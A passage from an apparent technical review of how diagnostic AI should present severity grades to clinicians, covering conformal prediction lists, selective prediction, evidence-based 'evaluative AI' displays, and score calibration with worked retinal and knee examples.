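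Their alternative is the ranked probability score, which weather forecasters have used for decades. It works with running totals. If F(k) is the total score of the k lowest grades, then the value for a candidate grade y on a five-grade scale is

$$\text{RPS}(y) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big(F(k) - I_k(y)\big)^2$$

where I_k(y) is 1 if y is among the k lowest grades and 0 if it is not. A candidate gets a large value when much of the score lies far from it on the scale. The value then replaces "one minus the score" in the four steps. For the two example images it comes out as follows.

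| Candidate grade | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Severe | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Proliferative | 0.62 | 0.77 |

With a cut-off of 0.20, image A gives "none, mild, moderate" and image B gives "none, mild". In image A, "mild" does as well as "none" despite its score of 0.10, because it lies between the two grades with most of the total score. These lists never skip a grade. In the example with proliferative disease at 0.35, the three-grade list becomes "moderate, severe, proliferative", and the true grade lies on average 0.30 grades outside it, compared with 0.74 for the other list. On retinal photographs, breast tissue and other data, Haas and colleagues found that their lists tended to miss the true grade by less, although a rival method often produced shorter lists.

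A list of likely grades can correctly skip one in the middle, though. If a photograph shows one dark spot that is either dust or a small haemorrhage, the right grade is either none or moderate, and mild is the least likely of the three. Adding mild to the list to fill the gap hides this from the clinician, while a chart of all five scores would show it.

### What the 90% guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over cases. If a clinic keeps applying the method to patients like those in the calibration set, about 90% of its lists will contain the true grade, but the chance for a particular patient can be higher or lower. If the scores are calibrated, the chance is 0.85 for image A's list of none and moderate and 0.95 for image B's list of none and mild, though both lists come with the same 90% guarantee.

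Even specialists word this loosely. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says a 95% list of two diseases, B and D, means that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, count this kind of reading as an error and compare it to the common misreading of 95% confidence intervals.

A method can meet its 90% guarantee overall and still be dangerous for the patients who need a specialist. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate disease or worse, and so need a specialist. If the lists contain the true grade for 880 of the other 900 patients but only 20 of these 100, the overall rate is exactly 90%, even though the lists omit the true grade for four in five of the patients who need a specialist.

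Lu and colleagues found a milder version of this in real scans. They tested their method on 6,093 gradings from 409 patients. The lists averaged 1.28 grades and contained the true grade 90.1% of the time, close to the 90% target. But the rate was 98.6% at the highest of the six spinal levels, where stenosis is rare, and 83.2% at the level where stenosis was worst on average. The rate was also lower for mild and moderate stenosis than for none and severe. Two-thirds of the gradings were "none", so easy cases offset the hard ones in the overall rate.

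A developer can ask for a separate guarantee for each group of patients, but that takes more data, and severe cases are scarce. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) built lists designed to limit severe errors in three kinds of medical image. It could certify an error limit of 5% in two of them but could not certify 1% in any, because there were too few severe cases. Even if a method makes no errors, it takes 299 cases to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The study also had to correct for testing several claims at once, which raises the number further.

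The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from those in the calibration set, for example because the clinic buys a new camera. With 99 calibration images, the long-run rate for a given cut-off is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, and halving that margin takes four times as many images.

### The 2024 trial of prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether people decide better with such lists. The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The main experiment had 450 paid participants from an online recruitment platform, and follow-up experiments brought the total to 600. The trial did not recruit clinicians, and none of the tasks required clinical training.

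Each participant did one of three tasks. One was to name an everyday object, from 20 options, after seeing a photograph for 0.22 seconds. The others were to pick the emotion in a Reddit comment and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, each from 10 options. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the main difference was that the conformal lists varied in length. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and a short list indicated fairly high model confidence.

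People shown conformal lists were more accurate on every task than people shown three answers. The effect sizes were 0.5 for objects, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for names, where 1 means that the group averages differed by as much as individual participants typically did. On emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three answers. Compared with no help, conformal lists had effsizes of 0.8 to 1.0. The lists did not consistently make people faster, which weakens the claim that a shorter display saves attention.

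Accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9% when Cresswell and colleagues gave a new group longer conformal lists, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Across the tasks, the lists helped most when they contained a single answer.

For severity grading, the result supports a list of varying length over one of fixed length. It leaves open whether a list is better than a chart of scores, because Cresswell and colleagues deliberately showed no scores and did not test the top label alone. On emotions and names, people with conformal lists were also less accurate than the model's top answer alone. Two features of the trial may have made the lists seem more useful than they would be for severity grading. Participants saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the list, whereas a clinician may wait a year to find out. Cutting 20 options to two also narrows a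 search far more than cutting five grades to three.

### Acting on a list

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a list of grades is undefined because the list doesn't show how likely each grade is. Calibrated probabilities let a clinician work out the expected loss from each action and choose the action with the lowest, whatever the losses are. With only a list, the clinician has to adopt some rule for turning it into a decision, and rules that look reasonable conflict with each other.

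Consider image B's list, "none, mild", with a missed referral ten times as bad as a needless one. Here is how three clinicians might act on it:

- One divides the probability equally between the listed grades and ignores the rest. Neither grade calls for referral, so the patient goes home.
- Another prepares for the worst grade on the list. That is mild, so the patient again goes home.
- A third takes the 90% to apply to this patient, which leaves a 0.10 chance for moderate, severe and proliferative disease together. That is above 1/11, so the patient sees a specialist.

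The chance of referable disease is 0.05 according to the scores, which is below the threshold, so the patient should go home. A clinician who sees the scores can also use a lower threshold for a patient who tends to miss appointments, which isn't possible with the list alone.

Hullman and colleagues allow one exception. Kiyani and others recently showed that the best strategy for someone who wants to limit the worst plausible outcome, and who knows only the list and its guarantee, is to treat the listed grades as the only possibilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case. Such caution may suit medicine. In retinal screening, it would mean referring everyone whose list includes moderate disease, which would lead to many needless appointments if the lists are long.

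Hullman and colleagues describe limits to the argument for probabilities too. It requires calibrated scores, which networks often lack. It also applies straightforwardly only when the clinician has no information that the network lacks. A clinician who has examined the patient can do worse by trusting a calibrated probability over better evidence of their own. Lists share this limit, because the software computes them from the same photograph. Some clinicians also won't use probabilities as the theory prescribes.

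They also give the most careful version of the attention argument. If checking each possibility takes effort, a person facing about 1,000 labels may reasonably check only a few and use a list to choose them. A list saves little effort when there are only five grades, so this argument is much stronger for a diagnosis with hundreds of candidates than for severity grading.

### Hiding the output

Sometimes the list contains every grade, and the clinician learns only that the network can't help. Lu and colleagues checked the 70 scans with the longest lists and found metal implants, patient movement, a tumour or another serious anomaly in 17 of them, compared with 5 in a random sample of 70. They suggested that software could flag such cases or hide its output on them. Hiding output that is likely to be wrong is called selective prediction. Its supporters usually assume that a clinician who sees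 no output will decide as they would without the model.

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The task was to diagnose and treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. The model scored each cause from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the patient probably had it.

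Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with the model's help. For those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every score, and the other 134 saw a version that replaced the misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers, who knew the right answers, chose by hand which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and the model's average accuracy on those 28 was 10%. A real system would have to predict which of its outputs were wrong, so the experiment tested hiding scores under close to ideal conditions.

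The table shows how clinicians did on those 28 predictions.

| | Alone | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The wrong scores lowered diagnostic accuracy, even though the clinicians could see a score for every condition. This supports the critics' point that showing more scores does not prevent a wrong one from misleading people. The study did not quite test grade scores, because each condition had its own separate score and there was no runner-up to consider. Accuracy fell from 68% to 45% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less medical training than physicians, and from 64% to 58% among physicians.

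Hiding the wrong scores brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its starting point. It also kept the benefit of the good predictions, which raised accuracy from 80% to 86% in both groups. Judged by overall accuracy alone, selective prediction would look like a clear success.

But the clinicians decided differently when the model deferred than when they worked alone. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, which was statistically significant, while false alarms fell. This is the pattern one would expect if the message made clinicians less willing to say that a condition was present, rather than less able to detect it.

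Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, because people are used to warning systems that stay silent when there is nothing to report. Before they could continue, clinicians in the selective group had to answer a question confirming that a deferred condition could be present or absent, but misses still rose. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the conditions they covered. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may settle on heart failure because it comes to mind first. The clinicians also rated cases with hidden scores as slightly harder, so the deferral message may have led them to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

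A retinal grader that hid its output would hide all five grades at once, so no remaining score could draw attention away. The first explanation would still apply, perhaps more strongly, because most photographs in a screening clinic come back as "none", and a tired reader may well assume that a blank result would have too. But the grader would tend to hide its output for blurred, unusual or borderline images, which need the closest look. Jabbour and colleagues propose formally training clinicians to keep considering a condition when the model defers, but they have not tested whether this would work.

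## The argument for showing evidence instead of scores

A chart of five scores and a short list of grades come from the same numbers, and neither shows what in the image produced them. The network scored image A 0.35 for moderate disease, but the clinician can't tell whether that came from a small haemorrhage or a speck of dust. A clinician who disagrees with the score has little basis for deciding whether to accept it. Some researchers would therefore show the reasons on the screen and leave the grade to the clinician.

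### Bluster and Prudence

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023) explains the idea in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by describing two friends. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence never gives an answer, but asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. Most decision software works like Bluster, although only three of more than 100 people polled at a talk preferred Bluster to Prudence.

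Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The software may rule out unlikely options but need not recommend one. The clinician picks a diagnosis to consider, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then pick another. If a clinician selected "moderate" for image A, the software might show a possible haemorrhage below the macula as evidence for that grade and the absence of fatty deposits as evidence against it.

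Miller thinks a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer and stop looking for evidence against it, and suspects that probabilities do the same because people fixate on the most likely option. One suggestion is to highlight every option whose probability is close to the highest, and perhaps withhold the numbers. With a margin of 0.20, this would highlight "none" and "moderate" for image A, and "none" and "mild" for image B.

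Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. Neither the top label nor the full five-bar chart gives clinicians any evidence with which to test a first impression.

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. The stakes in retinal screening are high enough, but clinicians lack the time. A clinic with 100 photographs to read could hardly ask its clinicians to explore the software's evidence for each one, though it might ask them to do so for the few where their grade differs from the network's.

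### Weighing the evidence for two adjacent grades

Software can put a number on each piece of evidence by asking how much more often it turns up under one diagnosis than under the others. If h is the diagnosis under consideration, h̄ is everything else it could be, and x is one finding, then the weight of evidence is

$$\text{weight}(h \mid x) = \ln\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})} = \ln\frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(\bar{h} \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar{h})}$$

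where ln is the natural logarithm. A positive weight supports the diagnosis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means that the finding makes no difference. The right-hand side gives the same quantity as a change in the odds: the log odds of the diagnosis after the finding, minus the log odds before it.

Suppose a clinician has narrowed a retinal diagnosis down to mild or moderate disease, and the software reports two findings. The percentages are invented.

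| Finding | How often in moderate retinas | How often in mild retinas | Ratio | Weight for "moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red spot with ragged edges | 60% | 15% | 4.00 | +1.39 |
| No fatty deposits detected | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| Total | | | 2.95 | +1.08 |

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the clinician can add up the weights. The total of 1.08 means that the two findings together are 2.95 times as likely in a moderate retina as in a mild one. Adding the weights, like combining a reading and the scores, assumes that the findings are independent for a given grade. Listing one haemorrhage as both a red spot and a dark patch would therefore count it twice.

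Converting the total to a probability requires the starting odds, meaning how common each grade is relative to the other. If the two grades were equally common, the chance of moderate disease would be 75%. If mild disease were five times as common, the chance would be only 37%, even though the evidence favours "moderate". A calibrated score already includes the starting odds, but a clinician shown only the weights has to supply them.

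When comparing two grades, the scores already give the total weight of what the network found in the photograph, provided the scores are calibrated and the two grades are equally common. The network scored image A 3.5 times as high for moderate as for mild, so the total is the logarithm of 3.5, or 1.25. The evidence display adds the breakdown, which matters most when one item is wrong. In the table, a clinician who recognises the ragged red spot as dust can strike out its +1.39, and the remaining −0.31 favours "mild". A clinician with only the scores may also see the dust, but doesn't know how much of the score depended on it.

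With five grades, the comparison is harder to interpret because h̄ combines four of them. Extensive bleeding supports "moderate" over "none", but it also supports "severe" over "moderate". A single weight for "moderate" against all the other grades mixes these opposing effects.

### Tests on house prices and incomes

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal on 302 lay people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, given six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group saw a model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction. The third saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction, the display closest to Prudence. By design, the model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

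| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answer and whether it was right, so it penalises confident mistakes. People shown evidence for every price had the best score, and their lead over each of the other two groups was statistically significant. The evidence also cut over-reliance on the model by about 21 percentage points, but it raised under-reliance by 6.6 points, which Le and colleagues call small.

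Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it were right about 90 houses in 100 and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Compared with showing a prediction and its evidence, showing evidence for every price would lead them to follow about two fewer wrong predictions and reject about six more right ones. The two effects balance when the model is right about 76% of the time. That figure is rough, because people would probably rely more on a model that was usually right. Still, testing with a model that is wrong half the time makes any display that reduces reliance on the model look better than it would with a more accurate one.

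In a second experiment, another 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed that two prices had about equally strong support. A clinician who saw a score of 0.50 beside one of 0.45 would learn roughly the same thing.

The approach did worse in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Participants used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. The group that could click to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score of the five groups, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for those who saw only the model's estimate. Those differences could be due to chance. The group with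 the evidence available was also slower, taking about 52 seconds per person judged, compared with 41 for the group that saw only the estimate, and this difference was statistically significant.

Only 57 of the 91 people in the clicking group opened the evidence in every round. Miller had already conceded that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. Le and colleagues' participants saw the evidence without having to request it, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Kornowicz also found in a pretest that people had trouble understanding evidence shown as bar charts, and so added written descriptions.

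Judging house prices and incomes takes no training, and experts may use evidence differently. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians contrasting explanations to weigh, as a judge would. The clinicians became more confident, particularly on complex diagnoses, though this is welcome only if accuracy rises too. The method helped less experienced users less, perhaps because it took more mental effort.

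### A skin cancer tool

Miller sketched an interface for diagnosing skin cancer that highlighted three of seven possible diagnoses and listed the evidence for and against whichever one the doctor chose. Le, Miller and colleagues built a working version, EvaSKan, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). The user uploads a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and selects one of the seven diagnoses, such as melanoma. The software then outlines features in the photograph and gives each a weight for or against that diagnosis. Beside each feature, it shows five training images with the same feature so the user can judge whether they match.

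One version uses 12 features with names that dermatologists know, such as "irregular streaks" and "blue whitish veil". In the other, the software finds its own features and labels them only by number, so the doctor has to work out what "Feature 3" is. That could be hard in a clinic, but the software could also find patterns that nobody has named.

Explaining the diagnosis in terms of a few features barely changed accuracy. On 140 test images, an ordinary network scored 80.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The version with numbered features scored 80.6 using only eight of them, and the version with named features scored 79.5. Le and colleagues did not test the software with skin specialists, leaving that for later work, so these results show that it can sort lesions but not that its evidence helps a doctor.

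### Reasoning against a list of diagnoses

A larger test with clinicians came in 2026. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, which made 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model now long superseded, in one of three forms:

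- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. (The abstract prints these gains with a per cent sign, but the results section gives them as percentage points.) Radiologists who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and those who saw only the diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate, but both gains could be due to chance.

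When the model's first choice was wrong, listing four alternatives with it did not make radiologists less likely to accept it. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to show alternatives. Radiologists with the list recorded the wrong first choice in 63% of readings where the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80% where it was not. With a bare diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. With reasoning, where a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation, the figure was 30%.

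But the groups received advice of different quality. The model's reasoning reached the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, while its list put the right diagnosis first in 13. Radiologists with the list therefore saw a wrong first choice more often. These errors were also on different cases, where the wrong answer may have been more tempting.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in several ways, with mixed results. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, reasoning remained clearly ahead of the list. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and skills, the lead shrank to 3.9 points and could have been due to chance. On the cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning. This comparison excludes the cases where the format changed the model's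 answer, and its help could matter most in those cases.

The experiment is evidence against ranked lists in prose, but only weak evidence against a chart of grade scores. GPT-4 calculated no probabilities for its list, so the list didn't show whether the first choice was far ahead of the second or barely ahead, whereas a chart of scores would.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses may create an illusion of completeness, so that doctors stop looking for a sixth. This concern doesn't apply to a chart of all five grades on a severity scale, because the chart is complete. It is harder to dismiss the concern that the radiologists followed the top item, since clinicians might follow the tallest bar in a chart in much the same way.

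The result does not favour Prudence either, because the winning format gave one diagnosis and argued for it, as Bluster would. The result is evidence for giving reasons, but not for withholding the recommendation.

### Marked regions in retinal photographs

In retinal grading, the most natural evidence to show is the lesion itself. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, built a network that divides a photograph into small overlapping squares, computes the evidence of disease in each, and averages the results to produce its output. The software can draw boxes around the squares that contributed most. These boxes come directly from the network's calculation, whereas a separate method computes the heatmaps that Sayres and colleagues added to grade scores afterwards. On 65 photographs in which ophthalmologists had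 marked the lesions, 96% of the boxed regions contained one.

Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, then read photographs under three conditions, with 60 images per condition divided equally among no, mild and moderate retinopathy. They decided only whether any retinopathy was present, so mild disease counted as a positive. The network was right on 75% of the images by design.

| | Alone | Predicted class and confidence | Class, confidence and boxes |
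|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from showing readers the predicted class and its confidence. Adding boxes raised accuracy by another 2.8 percentage points overall, too little to distinguish from chance with six readers. The boxes seemed to help most with mild disease, where the evidence may be a single microaneurysm that is easy to overlook. For those cases, the improvement over working alone was statistically significant, but the further 11.6 points from adding boxes were not.

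The time saving is better supported. Readers were about a quarter faster with boxes than without, presumably because they knew where to look. Djoumessi and colleagues do not mention randomising the order of the conditions, though, so practice may account for some of the speed. When the network was wrong, they found no significant effect of the boxes on accuracy, but 15 such images per condition were too few to rule out moderate harm.

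The study tested adding evidence to a prediction, and the boxes marked evidence for disease but none against it. No participant saw a score for each of the five grades. The results give some reason to show marked regions beside the network's output, but they do not show whether the regions could replace that output.

### When the evidence is persuasive and wrong

Critics reply that evidence can mislead just as a score can, and may be more convincing. In Le and colleagues' second experiment, every weight for one house supported a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. The true price was high, but every participant chose medium. Showing evidence both for and against did not help them, because the model was wrong about both.

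Doctors can also trust false diagnoses when the AI explains them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box around the abnormality plus a written report as the best of several kinds of explanation. Across all the kinds tested, 50% of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The explanations didn't prevent this trust, though the figure doesn't show that they caused it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in Nature Medicine in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images of skin. The study found that adding explanations to the AI's recommendation could do more harm than good in some situations.

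Boxes around lesions have a particular weakness when the network misses disease, because it has no lesion to mark. A photograph without boxes may reassure a clinician the way one labelled "none" does.

False alarms can be convincing because the highlighted abnormalities are often real. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the network had wrongly and confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained abnormalities, such as microaneurysms, but too few or too slight for a diagnosis of retinopathy. A clinician who checked every box would have found an abnormality in most of them, and could easily have accepted the wrong answer.

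## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

Every calculation for images A and B assumed that the scores were calibrated. Image A scores 0.40 for moderate disease or worse, far above the referral threshold of 1/11, so the patient should be referred to a specialist. But if only 5 in every 100 images with scores like A's show such disease, the patient should not be referred. "None" could still be the best single guess, so the error would matter little if clinicians saw only the top label. The full display also shows them the lower scores, which would be badly wrong.

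### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose two networks choose the same grade for each of 100 images and are right on 80 of them. One always gives its chosen grade a score of 0.99, and the other always gives it 0.55. They are equally accurate because accuracy depends only on which grade scores highest. Calibration depends on the size of the scores, so the first network is overconfident and the second is underconfident.

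Training tends to make networks overconfident. Most classifiers learn by reducing the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the score given to the correct grade. The loss is 0.105 when the correct grade scores 0.90, and 0.010 when it scores 0.99. Even after a network gets nearly all its training images right, training can still reduce the loss by raising scores that are already high. The network then gives similarly high scores on new images, including some that it gets wrong.

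*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network trained to sort everyday photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its log loss on new photographs got worse even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. After training, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12.7 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for a much older five-layer design. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to prove the cause.

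### Calibration for the top label and for each grade

A network is calibrated for its top label if, among all images whose highest score is c, the top label is right for a fraction c. It is calibrated for each grade if the same holds for every score on the chart, including the low ones. If Y is the true grade and p_k is the score for grade k, the two conditions are

$$P(Y = \text{top label} \mid \text{highest score} = c) = c$$

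$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every grade } k$$

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond temperature scaling* that some researchers check only the first, weaker condition. In an invented example of what this check can miss, the network gives all 1,000 photographs in a set the same scores, with zero for the two highest grades.

| Grade | Score | Photographs that truly have it |
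|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 800 |
| Mild | 0.15 | 50 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 150 |

The top label is right 80% of the time, matching its score. But moderate disease is three times as common as its score of 0.05, and mild disease is only a third as common as its score. A clinician who trusts the 0.05 sends all 1,000 patients home, although their true chance of referable disease is 0.15, which is above the referral threshold of 0.09.

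Calibrating each grade separately doesn't guarantee that the combined score for moderate or worse is calibrated, because errors on images with different mixes of scores can cancel out within a grade. Of the definitions Kull and colleagues give, only the strictest, which considers all the scores together, guarantees this. A developer whose network guides referral should check the combined score directly.

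Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the images into bins by their highest score, find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|$$

In screening, a low average calibration error can hide large errors on the images where a clinician is most likely to consult the scores. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images have an average top score of 0.97, and the network is right on 97% of them. The other 100 have an average top score of 0.60, but the network is right on only 35%. The average error is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, even though the scores overstate the network's accuracy on the doubtful images by 25 percentage points.

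Radiologists grade arthritis on knee X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no arthritis) through 1 (doubtful), 2 (early) and 3 (moderate) to 4 (end-stage). *KneeFS-Net* (Alam, Mahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that assigns these grades and reports a low overall calibration error of 0.046 on 826 knees from the same archive as the training images. The network identified every end-stage knee, but only 42% of the knees it labelled "doubtful" had that grade in the reference standard. That overall error doesn't show how far to trust a score of 0.30 for "doubtful".

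Scores with low calibration error can still be useless. If 80% of a clinic's patients have no retinopathy, software that shows 0.80 for "none" on every image, with the other grades at their usual rates, is perfectly calibrated but gives the clinician no information about the individual patient. Kull and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a measure such as the Brier score or the log loss, which also depends on how well the scores distinguish one image from another.

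### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw outputs by one number, T, before the softmax. Dividing by 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every score and rescaling the results to sum to one. In general,

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here is an invented network with only three grades, at a temperature of 2.

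| Grade | Original score | Square root | Score at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.949 | 0.69 |
| Mild | 0.08 | 0.283 | 0.21 |
| Moderate or worse | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.373 | 1.00 |

The order of the grades is the same and the top label is still "none", so the network's accuracy doesn't change. But "none" was 45 times as likely as "moderate or worse" and is now less than 7 times as likely. The chance of referable disease has risen from well below the 0.09 threshold to just above it. Only a clinician shown all the scores, rather than just the label, would see that the patient's apparent risk had changed.

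The developer chooses the temperature by trying different values on expert-graded images that the network did not train on, and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. A temperature above 1 spreads the scores more evenly across the grades, and one below 1 concentrates them. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, adjusting this one number cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.7 percentage points to 1.0.

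Temperature scaling can't correct the error in the 1,000 photographs above, where the network scored mild above moderate although moderate was more common, because no temperature changes the order of the scores. Kull and colleagues found a similar failure in a network that sorted photographs into ten categories. After temperature scaling, the network passed a statistical test of top-label calibration at the 1% level but clearly failed the test for separate categories. Its scores were consistently too high for one category and too low for another.

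Dirichlet calibration can adjust each grade's score separately and take the other grades' scores into account. On a five-grade scale, it has 30 numbers to fit, compared with one for temperature scaling. To fit them, a developer would need labelled images of every grade, and severe cases are scarce.

### An early chart of all five grades

Researchers proposed showing scores for every grade well before anyone routinely checked whether such scores were calibrated. In *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs*, Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 18,376 knee images and tested it on 5,960 knees from a different study. They had the network report a probability for each Kellgren–Lawrence grade because the scale is ambiguous and experts often disagree about it. They thought seeing the probabilities would remind practitioners that severity does not fall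 into separate categories. They also expected the probabilities to help inexperienced readers and shorten their training.

Their tests measured accuracy and agreement with the experts, and average accuracy across the grades was 67%. They did not establish that a displayed 0.30 meant 30%, and one design choice gives a reason for doubt. To imitate several readers grading the same knee, they trained three networks and added up the raw outputs before applying softmax. Adding three sets of raw outputs is the same as averaging them and then using a temperature of one-third, which sharpens the scores. If all three networks score a knee 0.60 for "early" and 0.40 for "doubtful", the sum gives

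$$\frac{0.60^3}{0.60^3 + 0.40^3} = \frac{0.216}{0.280} \approx 0.77$$

The combined display shows 0.77 and 0.23, although no single network gave any grade a score above 0.60. The formula treats the three outputs as independent evidence, but they come from similar networks given the same image. Combining the scores this way could happen to correct for underconfidence in the individual networks, but only a calibration check would show whether it does.

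### A clinic with a different disease rate

Scores that are right in one clinic can be wrong in another, because they partly reflect how common each grade was among the development images. A faint red spot is more likely to be dust where few patients have retinopathy than where most do. If the disease looks the same in both places and only the rates differ, there is a simple correction. For each grade, divide its share of the clinic's patients by its share of the development images, multiply the score by that ratio, and rescale:

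$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\, r_k}{\sum_j p_j\, r_j}, \qquad r_k = \frac{\text{share of grade } k \text{ in the clinic}}{\text{share of grade } k \text{ in development}}$$

Suppose image A's scores are calibrated for the development images, and the network moves to a screening clinic with less disease.

| Grade | Development share | Clinic share | Ratio | Image A score | Product | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
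| None | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.79 |
| Mild | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 20% | 8% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | 0.14 |
| Severe | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Proliferative | 5% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.00 | 1.014 | 1 (rounded) |

The chance of moderate disease or worse falls from 0.40 to about 0.15. The patient should still see a specialist if a missed referral is ten times as bad as a needless one, but not if it is only five times as bad.

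The scores can also understate the chance of referable disease. In a hospital eye clinic where 20% of patients have no retinopathy, 20% have mild disease, 35% moderate, 15% severe and 10% proliferative, image B's chance of referable disease rises from 0.05 to 0.10, which is just enough for a referral. The most likely grade changes from "none" to "mild".

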